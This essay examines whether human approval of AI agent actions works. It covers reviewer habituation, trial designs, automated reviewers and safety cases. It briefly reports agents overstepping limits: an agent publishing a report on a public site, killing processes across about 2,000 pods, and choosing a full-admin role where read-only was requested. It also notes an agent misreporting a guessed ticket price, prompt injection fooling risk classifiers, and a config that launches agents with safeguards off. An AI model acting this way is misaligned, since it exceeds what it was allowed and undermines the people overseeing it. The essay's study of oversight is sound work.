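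The way Anthropic selected the sessions creates a separate problem, because the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose that each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 contained serious unrequested harm, and that the pipeline flagged all 63:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
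| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

In this invented case, the modes are equally safe and the whole gap comes from the flagging. That could happen if blocked actions made the pipeline more likely to flag a session, since auto mode seems to block more. If the pipeline flagged manual sessions more often instead, the real gap would be larger than the published one. Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing the share of sessions it flagged in each mode and grading a random sample of the unflagged ones.

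Auto mode may well be safer, because the automated reviewer also did far better in the controlled trial. But the ratio of 6.3 to 2.4 doesn't reliably measure how much safer, or show whether manual approval is better than no approval. Anthropic could get a rough idea of whether it is by grading sessions in the mode that bypasses prompts, though the people who use that mode also chose it.

### A judge with and without a risk score

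A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided these selection problems by randomising, though it tested how a machine's advice affects a human's decisions instead of the reverse. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a promise to return or to require cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal record to predict misconduct, and the system then recommends one of these options. The researchers showed the judge this recommendation in a random half of cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) calls the trial the first field experiment of its kind.

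*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analyses interim data on 1,891 cases:

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| System recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |

The judge agreed with the system slightly more often after seeing its recommendation, but the judge's error rate did not change significantly. This fits the wider evidence on courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude in *Man and Machine* that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

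The selective labels problem made the error rate hard to measure, but the researchers used randomisation to get around it. Because the groups were randomised, the share of people who would behave well if released on a promise should be the same in both. Each of these people either gets that release and behaves, which the records show, or gets unnecessary cash bail, which they don't show. If the share who are released on a promise and behave is two percentage points lower in one group, the share who get unnecessary cash bail must be two points higher.

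A company can use the same reasoning to count wrong refusals without judging any refused action. If it randomises the approval step and 2% fewer acceptable actions run in the group that has it, reviewers wrongly refused about 2% of the acceptable actions. This works only if the agent would propose the same actions in both groups. In the trial, the arrested person was not supposed to know whether the judge had seen the recommendation. Likewise, the agent should not know whether a person will review its actions. If it knows, the comparison still measures the total effect of the approval step, including changes in the agent's behaviour, but no longer shows how many refusals were wrong.

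The judge also improved on the system. When shown a recommendation for cash bail, the judge still released the person on a promise 48% of the time. Always following the system would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. For new violent crime, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* finds that the judge's decisions were better than the system's if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a release that ends in such a crime. Below that ratio, the data do not show which is better.

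Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found the opposite for most of the judges they studied, so the value of human overrides evidently depends on the judge and the algorithm. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the Dane County judge. But neither Llama 3 nor a simple formula is a good guide to how a judge would compare with current AI systems.

### People overseeing biased recommendations

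*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

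The researchers compared three conditions:

- 460 people had no AI advice.
- 474 had a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 had a "generic" system that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. They were warned that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

People followed the two systems' advice equally often. Without advice, they favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system.

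That is true if the alternative is a person deciding alone, but anyone considering removing the reviewer needs to know what the AI would have done alone. The study had no condition in which the AI decided alone. People often ignored the advice, and chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time even when the grades were two steps apart. Their choices may therefore have been less biased than the generic system's. However, most of them would have earned more by always following either system.

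HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a later experiment in which people chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations. Their choices again moved towards the bias in the recommendations. This experiment, too, measured how advice affects human decisions, so it doesn't show what a human approval adds to an agent's decision.

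### Do people improve on the AI alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people and AI working together with each working alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is an automated version, in which AI agents find and analyse new studies. It covers 420 papers on generative AI. Both papers report Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

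| Combination compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever did better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Without a reviewer, the agent would act alone, so a comparison with people alone can't show whether the reviewer helps. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis included a measurement of the AI alone.

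The average for 2024 also combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = +0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from the same study, and the AI was right 73% of the time in both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

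If this pattern holds for approvals, reviewers will become less useful as agents overtake them. But most of these experiments measured average performance, while many approvals are mainly meant to stop a few very harmful actions. A reviewer who can only refuse also has fewer ways to spoil a good decision than someone who remakes it.

The results also vary. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022–23. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, now an old model, did better than GPT-4o alone.

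The usual experiment may also give people too little chance to learn when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only 10 had conditions where participants learned the right answer after each case. The human–AI combination tended to do better in those conditions (g = +0.12, compared with −0.17 without feedback), but the difference was uncertain, and no study had assigned feedback at random.

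### Experiments that a company can run

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends using data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. But data collected while approval is required only shows how well the agent works with approval. To learn what would happen without it, a company has to remove the step in some cases, delay it, or let some refused actions run.

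| Design | What it estimates | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Remove approval at random for reversible actions | Total effect of the step on those actions | The effect may differ for irreversible actions |
| Record the answer without enforcing it | Harm that refused actions would have caused | People may take less care if their answers don't count |
| Introduce the step at different times | Effect on teams that have it, compared with teams still waiting | The effect may change with time, or spread to waiting teams |

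The company can remove the approval step at random for actions that it can fully undo, such as edits to files with a saved copy. It should randomise whole tasks or users rather than single actions, because a refusal can change what the agent requests next. It then compares the harm done, the tasks finished and the time spent with and without approval. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that evaluations of oversight should also measure how well things recover after a person intervenes.

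If the company randomises users, it should count everyone in their original group, even those who later switch approvals off. Otherwise the approval group would lose its least patient members, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. Suppose harm is 0.2 percentage points lower across the whole approval group, but a third of its members switched approvals off. If approvals did nothing for those members, they lowered harm by about 0.3 points among the users who kept them on.

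A company can record a person's answers to approval requests without enforcing them. The person answers as usual, but the software runs the action either way. The company learns what refused actions would have done, which it can't learn from an ordinary log. It doesn't learn what the agent would have done after a refusal.

A variation that fixes this and keeps people's answers meaningful is for the company to enforce most refusals but let a few refused actions, chosen at random, proceed. Suppose that reviewers refuse 200 actions, and the company enforces 150 of the refusals and lets the other 50 actions run. If 10 of the 50 tasks (20%) end in harm, and 12 of the 150 (8%) still do because the agent found another harmful route, a refusal prevents harm 12% of the time. Users have to agree to such a trial in advance, and it should cover only reversible actions that don't require consent.

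In a **staggered introduction**, a company gives each team the approval step on a different date, in random order, and compares teams with and without it in the same week. If a new model arrives during the rollout, it affects both groups, so the company won't mistake its effect for that of the approvals. But reviewers may become less careful after the first weeks, so the company should report the effect separately for reviewers who are new to the step and those who are used to it.

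Anthropic's rollout of auto mode was staggered but not random. New sessions on individual and team plans switched to auto mode on August 14, 2026, while Enterprise customers were to follow later. One could compare the change in harm on individual and team plans with the change on Enterprise over the same weeks. This would be better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it assumes that harm would otherwise have changed equally for both groups.

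### When serious harm is rare

Companies often add an approval step after something has gone wrong, then compare the following year with the previous one. Suppose there were two serious incidents in the first year and none in the second. Even if the risk had not changed, both incidents would fall in the first year a quarter of the time. The comparison is more likely to mislead if the incidents prompted the company to add the approval step, because a more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually bad one. The company has probably also upgraded the agent in the meantime, which could explain some of the difference.

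Random assignment removes these biases, but it can't make rare events common. For an 80% chance of detecting that a step halves the rate of harm, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 47 / (rate of harm without the step)

If one task in 10,000 causes serious harm, each group needs about 470,000 tasks. A company that runs 2,000 tasks a day would need more than 15 months to run enough tasks for both groups, and it would have replaced the agent by then. Even after 30,000 tasks without a serious incident, the true rate could be as high as one in 10,000.

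Near misses are more common, so they can provide evidence sooner. Anthropic describes three actions that its automated reviewer stopped inside the company:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.
- Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are units of a computing cluster, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.
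- Someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

The first two would probably have caused damage within minutes. The third would only have made damage possible, and perhaps nobody would ever have misused the role. A company that counts near misses therefore has to estimate how likely each one was to cause harm and how bad the harm would have been.

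A count of blocked actions is a poor guide to what would have happened without the approval. Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a denial by the automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls evidence that the reviewer is useful. But a needless denial raises that figure as much as a useful one.

Counting near misses can also make an approval step look harmful. Every correct refusal creates a record of a near miss. Without the step, the same action might run and leave no record unless it caused obvious damage. To avoid this, the company can search both groups for smaller harms that actually occurred, such as a lost draft or a file shared too widely, using graders who don't know which group a task belongs to. If these harms occur in one task in 200, about 9,400 tasks per group are enough to detect a halving of that rate.

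The result for small harms tells us about serious harm only if the approval step affects both similarly. Reviewers might stop most accidental deletions but few data leaks, and the count of small harms would then mostly reflect the deletions. The company should therefore report each kind of harm separately, and use planted tests for dangers that are too rare or too serious to study this way.

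## Why do repeated approvals carry less information, and what restores it?

An approval step that works well at first may work badly later. In Anthropic's trial, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Several processes could cause such a decline, and a remedy for one may not help with another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists automation bias, decision fatigue, disengagement and loss of skill, and adds that review can become a formality long before any visible failure.

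### How attention fades

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps repeating. A user who has approved forty file listings may approve the next prompt before reading it. Hossain and colleagues cite two studies that found similar behaviour with older security prompts. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people read or understood the permission screens that appear when they install an app. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accept consent dialogs with little thought when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that how well a warning works depends strongly on its design, so a better-designed prompt may lose less of the user's attention.

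Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong. It doesn't require repetition, because a reviewer can trust an agent too much on the first request. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, some of whom treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct.

A reviewer can also lose situation awareness, her understanding of what the agent has done and what it is about to do. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. Someone who comes back to a prompt after half an hour may read every word and still not know where the file it mentions came from.

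Loss of skill is slower. In 1983, Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that people who hand routine work to a machine get less of the practice they need to step in when it fails. A student in the same interviews said their coding skills were getting rusty because AI generated everything. Skill matters for review, since advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed far more silent defects than beginners. But the experiment compared different people at one time, so it can't show that agents erode skill. Participants who often delegated work to agents were no better or worse at fixing the defects.

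Finally, a person may stop checking because checks rarely find anything. One interviewee checked the AI's work at first, then decided it was doing a good job and stopped. Another knew they were not checking and attributed this to a lack of discipline.

This can be a reasonable choice. Suppose a careful look costs 45 cents of a user's time and catches 45% of harmful actions, each of which would cost $500. If we ignore wrong refusals, looking is worthwhile only if

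p × 0.45 × $500 > $0.45

so p, the share of requests that are harmful, must be above 0.2%. A simple estimate of p after n requests without any harm is 1/(n + 2), which is known as Laplace's rule of succession. After 100 harmless requests the estimate is about 1%, and she should keep looking. After 500 it drops just below 0.2%, and she should stop.

But her record may be wrong. She may have approved a data leak in the second week and counted it as harmless because she noticed no sign of it. A new model or a prompt injection can also raise p suddenly. And she spends her own time on each check, while her employer or its customers may bear most of the harm, so she may stop checking sooner than they would want.

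### What skipped prompts do to the answers

Suppose that reviewers who read every prompt catch 45% of harmful actions and wrongly refuse 8.3% of acceptable ones, like the volunteers who saw Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt. They then start approving a random 69% of prompts without reading them. Both rates fall by 69%, to 14% and 2.6%. If half of the requests are harmful, each answer now carries about 0.03 bits of information instead of 0.13. The reviewers still read almost a third of the prompts, but their answers carry only a quarter as much information because nobody can tell which approvals followed a reading.

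Reviewers might instead read everything but refuse only on stronger evidence, as people do when they search for rare targets. That could give the same catch rate with a false-refusal rate of only about 1%. A company could tell the two patterns apart with planted tests and harmless controls, though it would need several hundred controls to distinguish 2.6% from 1%.

### Do people who review agents' code become less careful?

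*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects on GitHub. They wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 37% in the later half. Both rates are low because many reviews only leave a comment. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review among people's earliest reviews to 0.79 among their latest.

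Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the rise in approval rates better than a justified increase in trust, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments (a correlation of −0.56). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers mostly comment on problems, so better code would also bring more approvals and fewer comments.

Approval of code written by humans in the same projects fell from 38% in January 2025 to 29% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. Habituation to agents could explain this, but so could improvements in the agents. The researchers also found that a person's approvals rose with the number of agent reviews they had done and hardly at all with the calendar date, which counts against improving agents as the explanation. But reviewers gain experience as the months pass, so the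 effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Developers may also learn to give agents clearer tasks, which would improve the code they later review.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality. Researchers could get closer to an answer by checking whether the share of approved changes later found to contain bugs rose with the reviewer's experience.

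*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) analysed the same reviews and again found that approvals rose with experience rather than with the date. It also looked for early signs of habituation in the wording of comments. Many of these measures were weak, partly because half the comments have 11 words or fewer, and a careful reviewer may write the same short comment as a careless one, such as "rename this".

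### A reviewer with limited capacity

If each request uses up some attention, asking about more actions could make an agent less safe. Turan explores this possibility with a simulated reviewer who is perfect for the first C requests and then tires. Her catch rate on the nth request is

h(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With a capacity of C = 25, she catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Her catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each request, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

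Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents and labeled 83 of them dangerous. Software gave each action a risk score, allowed those that scored below a threshold and referred the rest to the simulated reviewer. Danger gets through when the software allows a dangerous action or the reviewer misses one. Turan tried different thresholds to see which let the least danger through.

| Capacity (C) | Best share of actions to refer | Danger getting through at that share | Danger getting through if everything is referred |
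|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A rough calculation shows where the 57% comes from. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly over 125 requests, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would miss none in the first 25 requests, an average of 41% in the next 40 and 80% in the last 60, or 52% overall. Turan's figure is a little higher, presumably because more of the dangerous actions came late in the list.

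Turan assumed the decline in this model, choosing the slope and the 20% floor without fitting either to data from real people, and states that the result follows from the assumed fatigue. The starting point is also unrealistic, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Two thirds of the actions in the model were dangerous, far more than in ordinary use. A company therefore can't use the table to decide how many requests to send to a person each day.

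The model does show how harmless requests could weaken review if people tire in roughly this way. A tired reviewer still catches a fifth of the dangerous actions she sees, which is better than letting them all through. Referring everything to her does worse only because harmless requests arrive before dangerous ones and use up her attention. If she could review the riskiest actions first, the extra requests would come last and wouldn't harm the earlier decisions. That isn't possible when an agent needs an answer before it can continue, but a company could sort finished code changes by risk before anyone reviews them.

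### Microsoft's studies of agent traces

Presenting the evidence better can make review less tiring. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 participants. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and produces a trace, or record, of its plan, actions and screenshots.

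In one study, participants gave an AI agent tasks and checked its work using the existing trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of the participants noticed. Participants found the trace long, repetitive and hard to pick up again after looking away.

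The researchers then tried three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart gives that impression while hiding a mistake within a step.

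For the final study, the researchers built an interface around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant part of the trace. Every participant judged four answers with the new interface and four with the standard one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
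| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

People who found errors found them faster than with the standard trace, but the 95% interval for this effect runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, so the gain in speed is uncertain. Accuracy barely changed. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either interface. The small improvement in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people wrongly rejected with the standard trace.

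The rise in confidence is worrying because it occurred when people were wrong. The new interface put a green tick beside each requirement the agent said it had met. The researchers based these annotations on the agent's own account, even where it was false, so a tick could appear beside a mistake. A reviewer who feels surer of a wrong answer is less likely to check it again or ask a colleague. However, the study is small, and participants could search the web themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

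### The case that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents fail to support reviewers and also make them worse at their job. Good oversight requires attention, situation awareness and skill. Long use of automated systems weakens all three, so people are least prepared for the rare, unfamiliar failures where human oversight matters most.

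Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train later models on it. But tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, so the next model learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even harder. The researchers want developers to treat reviewers' needs as seriously as the agent's capabilities, and companies that use agents to provide breaks, training and protection from productivity targets that reward quick approval.

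They answer three alternative views:

- People may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise one step in a long plan that is already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.
- Better explanations and logs might solve the problem. They agree that these help, but point out that users rarely study explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that no interface can make up for hours of continuous approvals.
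- Better-aligned AI might make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while regulations require oversight now. Training on the ratings of inattentive users could also teach a model to please them instead of serving them well.

The reply about explanations is the best supported, because the Microsoft studies found that a clearer display didn't help people catch more errors. The claim that people get worse over time has less support, since much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from people's own reports. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show that approving commands for six months makes someone worse at spotting a dangerous one. Yu and colleagues offer more direct evidence because they followed the same reviewers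 for months, but they can't rule out that the code improved.

Another objection, based on Anthropic's trial, is that a separate automated reviewer may already catch more than people do. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks only as a supplement, for properties that don't require judgement. If automated reviewers are also better at judgement, companies may help tired human reviewers most by giving them less to review.

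### Which remedies improve accuracy?

| Remedy | Effect on accuracy | Effect on speed or confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer requests | No improvement in an 18-action test | Fewer prompts, but no reliable saving in time with standing rules |
| Judging before seeing the agent's case | Proposed without a test | Proposed without a test |
| Showing consequences | Better than a conventional prompt, but uncertain against a log of the same facts | Faster than the log, slower than the conventional prompt |
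| Linking a checklist to the trace | Almost none | Probably faster, with more confidence in missed errors |
| Approving plans | Not measured | People reject plans more often than commands |
| Rotating reviewers | Proposed without a test | Proposed without a test |

**Fewer requests** should help if the main problem is fatigue or habituation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* partly tests this. People who saw 10 prompts instead of 18, because an automated reviewer handled the rest, were no better at stopping unrequested actions, and people who wrote standing rules were worse. The rules cut prompts to an average of 10.9 but saved only about 13 seconds once the time spent writing them was included (interval: 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost).

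However, the session took only about 11 minutes, which is probably too short for anyone to tire of prompts. The experiment shows that fewer requests don't make people more careful straight away, but it doesn't show what happens over weeks. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft argues that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. That makes sense if attention is limited, but it works only if the software can tell which actions those are.

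As a remedy for automation bias, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This is hard to do with approvals, because the user has to see the proposed action, which is itself the recommendation. A company could instead show her the exact command and her original instructions, and hide the agent's reasons until she answers. The company should keep her first answer, because she may move towards the agent's view once she reads its reasons, as people did in the recruitment experiment that HRD described.

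Users could also state their preferences before the task begins, but in the 18-action experiment, the outcome matched those preferences only about 75% of the time. Sabri's method also makes reviewers think before they answer, by having them predict what an action will do, but it has no results yet.

**Showing consequences** has the best evidence of improving accuracy. That evidence comes from the Cumulative Consent Ledger experiment, though most of the gain there came from showing people more facts.

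Unlike Microsoft's interface, the ledger didn't seem to make people overconfident. Hossain and colleagues measured how well confidence matched accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. The ledger scored 0.143 and the log 0.164. One possible reason is that the ledger took its facts from an independent record, while Microsoft's annotations followed the agent's account. The ledger also took more effort to use, with people rating its workload at 43 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire, compared with 27 for the conventional prompt. Each volunteer answered only 12 requests, so we don't know whether they would still read the ledger by the two-hundredth request.

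**Approving plans** could improve situation awareness, because the user learns at the start what the agent intends to do. It also replaces many small requests with one larger one. Claude Code users reject many plans, but not necessarily the ones they should. Plans also can't show guesses that the agent makes later. In the aquarium task, participants could review and edit the agent's plan, but the agent guessed the ticket price only after it had started work and failed to find the real one. Mitchell and colleagues also note that experienced developers tend to trust that the agent will follow its plan, which makes it easier to miss when the agent departs from it.

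People who stop checking because they never find anything need a reason to start again. Seeing a failure can give them one, but in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment the effect seemed to disappear after one correct task. Planted tests could remind people regularly, though Becker and colleagues' results suggest that the tests would help only with the kinds of danger they imitate.

**Rotation** would bring in reviewers who are not yet used to a particular agent. Yu and colleagues recommend it for code review, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people also alternate between working with and without AI to keep up their skills. A new reviewer may read more carefully but know less about the project, a drawback that neither group measures. She may not know, for example, that the server the agent wants to shut down runs payroll. A company could test rotation by applying it to a randomly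 chosen half of its reviewers and giving both halves the same planted tests. Some of the tests should depend on knowledge of the project, so that the company can also see which problems new reviewers miss because they lack it.

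## What should a deployer do when approvals add little?

If tests show that reviewers catch few harmful actions, the company should first correct its own estimate of how safe the agent is. A safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough to use, may count human approval as a safeguard with a success rate nobody has measured. In Anthropic's trial, the automated reviewer missed 11% of the 1,053 dangerous commands. A company that added a human reviewer and assumed that people stop 90% of the dangerous commands they see would expect about 12 to get past both reviewers, but 110 did.

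### Safety cases that assume good review

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on such an assumption. The researchers had 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave its confidence in each answer, and the answers with the lowest confidence would go to a human reviewer. The researchers calculated what share of answers people would have to review to reach a target reliability (the share of all cases that end with a correct answer).

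The researchers assumed that a reviewed case would end correctly 90% of the time, without having anyone review the answers, and repeated the calculation with other values. Lowering the figure to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review from 53% to 76%. It also reduced the highest target that any system could meet without sending every case to a person from at least 85% to 77.5%.

The less review improves an agent's decisions, the more of them a company has to review to reach its accuracy target. Suppose an agent is right 72% of the time, the target is 78%, and the company picks cases for review at random. If review raises accuracy on the reviewed cases to 90%, a gain of 18 points, reviewing a third of all cases is enough. If review raises it to only 80%, a gain of 8 points, the company has to review three quarters. If review raises it to only 76%, the company would miss the target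 even if it reviewed every case.

Chatrath and colleagues suggest reporting the lowest review success rate at which the system would still meet its target. For a target of 76%, Claude Opus 5 needed reviewers to be right in 69% of the cases they saw, while GPT-5.6-Luna needed 89%, just under the assumed 90%. A company can compare this minimum with its reviewers' measured success rate. For approvals, it should use the catch rate, because a reviewer who can only refuse doesn't supply the right answer.

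A company may also have to change how it describes the agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers of autonomy, from T0 (the agent only makes suggestions) to T4 (it acts within fixed limits without asking). At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or encounters a defined hazard. A deployment configured as T2 would be classified as T3 if the logs show that people approve reflexively.

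The idea is sound, but the indicators the paper lists (approval times, edit rates and rejection rates) are weak evidence on their own. The paper also suggests planting incorrect actions and measuring how many of them reviewers catch, which is a much better test. T3 may be too generous a label, because a real T3 agent can detect when it needs help, whereas an agent built for T2 may rely on a person to notice every problem. Hsu and colleagues point out that a T4 agent with well-tested limits can be safer than a T3 agent whose human fallback is unreliable.

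### Choosing a replacement

A company with a weak approval step has several options, and can use different ones for different actions.

| Option | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the request | Mistakes are cheap and easy to undo | Small mistakes can accumulate unnoticed |
| Restrict the agent | Damage would be severe and the agent rarely needs the action | Blocks useful work |
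| Use an automated reviewer | The danger is visible in the command and the user's instructions | Lacks knowledge that only people have |
| Ask only about severe or irreversible actions | People know something relevant, and software can pick these actions out | Misses dangers that the software sorts wrongly |
| Review a sample afterwards | The same mistake tends to recur and the company can undo it | Too late for a single irreversible action |
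| Improve the request | Reviewers pay attention but lack a fact | Does little for people who don't read |

**Dropping approval requests** for an action is right when even a perfect reviewer would prevent less harm than her time is worth. To judge this, the company should look at how often the action is harmful and how much damage it does. A high approval rate is not enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing an action automatically if users always approve it. But users might always approve database exports because they never look at them, and following the advice would then remove the prompt where it matters most.

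**Restricting the agent** protects equally well whether or not anybody is paying attention. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud systems, sets different rules for each environment. An agent can make changes freely in development, has to notify someone in staging (a rehearsal copy of the live system), and needs approval in production. The rules for deletion are stricter, so the agent needs approval to delete anything in development or staging and can't delete anything in production.

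Restrictions can backfire if they get in the way of ordinary work. According to Trębacz and colleagues, frustrated Codex users switch to a mode with no sandbox or write very broad permission rules. One configuration file at OpenAI always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with safeguards off. A company should therefore restrict actions that people seldom need and provide a safe way to do the rest. Wu and colleagues found in their survey that an agent's freedom depended far more on the developer than on the activity, so they recommend that teams agree on permissions together.

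**Asking only about serious actions** requires software that can recognise them. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations with agents, uses a simple rule based on where a file is. An agent can edit files inside the user's project folders without approval, but it always needs approval to write elsewhere in the home directory, because it could otherwise edit the file that sets its own permissions.

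AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends fixed rules over a language model for sorting requests by risk. A model that reads the same web page as the agent could follow the same planted instructions and mark a dangerous request as low-risk. Fixed rules are harder to manipulate but can't easily identify confidential files, so AWS lets a model contribute as long as fixed rules check the result.

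Some companies might prefer to have the agent ask for review when it is unsure, but agents vary in how well their stated confidence predicts their errors. In the study by Chatrath and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate without review (72.8% and 72.5%). To reach the target of 76% accuracy, people would have to review 39% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 30% of Sonnet 5's, whose stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values and would need every answer reviewed to meet the target.

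**Reviewing a sample afterwards** suits mistakes that recur. If an auditor checks 5% of actions at random and recognises the mistake when she sees it, she has a 64% chance of catching at least one instance of a mistake that happens 20 times, and a 90% chance if it happens 45 times. If the mistake happens only once, the chance is 5%, and any damage has been done by the time she finds it. This option therefore depends on good records and a way to undo actions. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited what their agents did.

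**Improving the request** is worth trying when the reviewer would recognise the danger if the request showed it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes an approval screen that shows the exact command and a preview of what it would change. The approval covers only that command and expires, so the agent can't use it later for something else. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking whether reviewers understand such a screen by asking them to predict what the action will affect and explain how they would reverse it. It also recommends giving the agent only the access the task needs, which limits the damage from a mistaken approval.

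### Auto-review and auto mode

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replaced many approvals with automated reviewers. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. When Codex requests an action outside its sandbox, a separate agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the action's likely effect, then allows or denies it. Trębacz and colleagues report that with Auto-review, Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

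| Test of Auto-review | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic cases in which the agent overreached | 90.3% denied |
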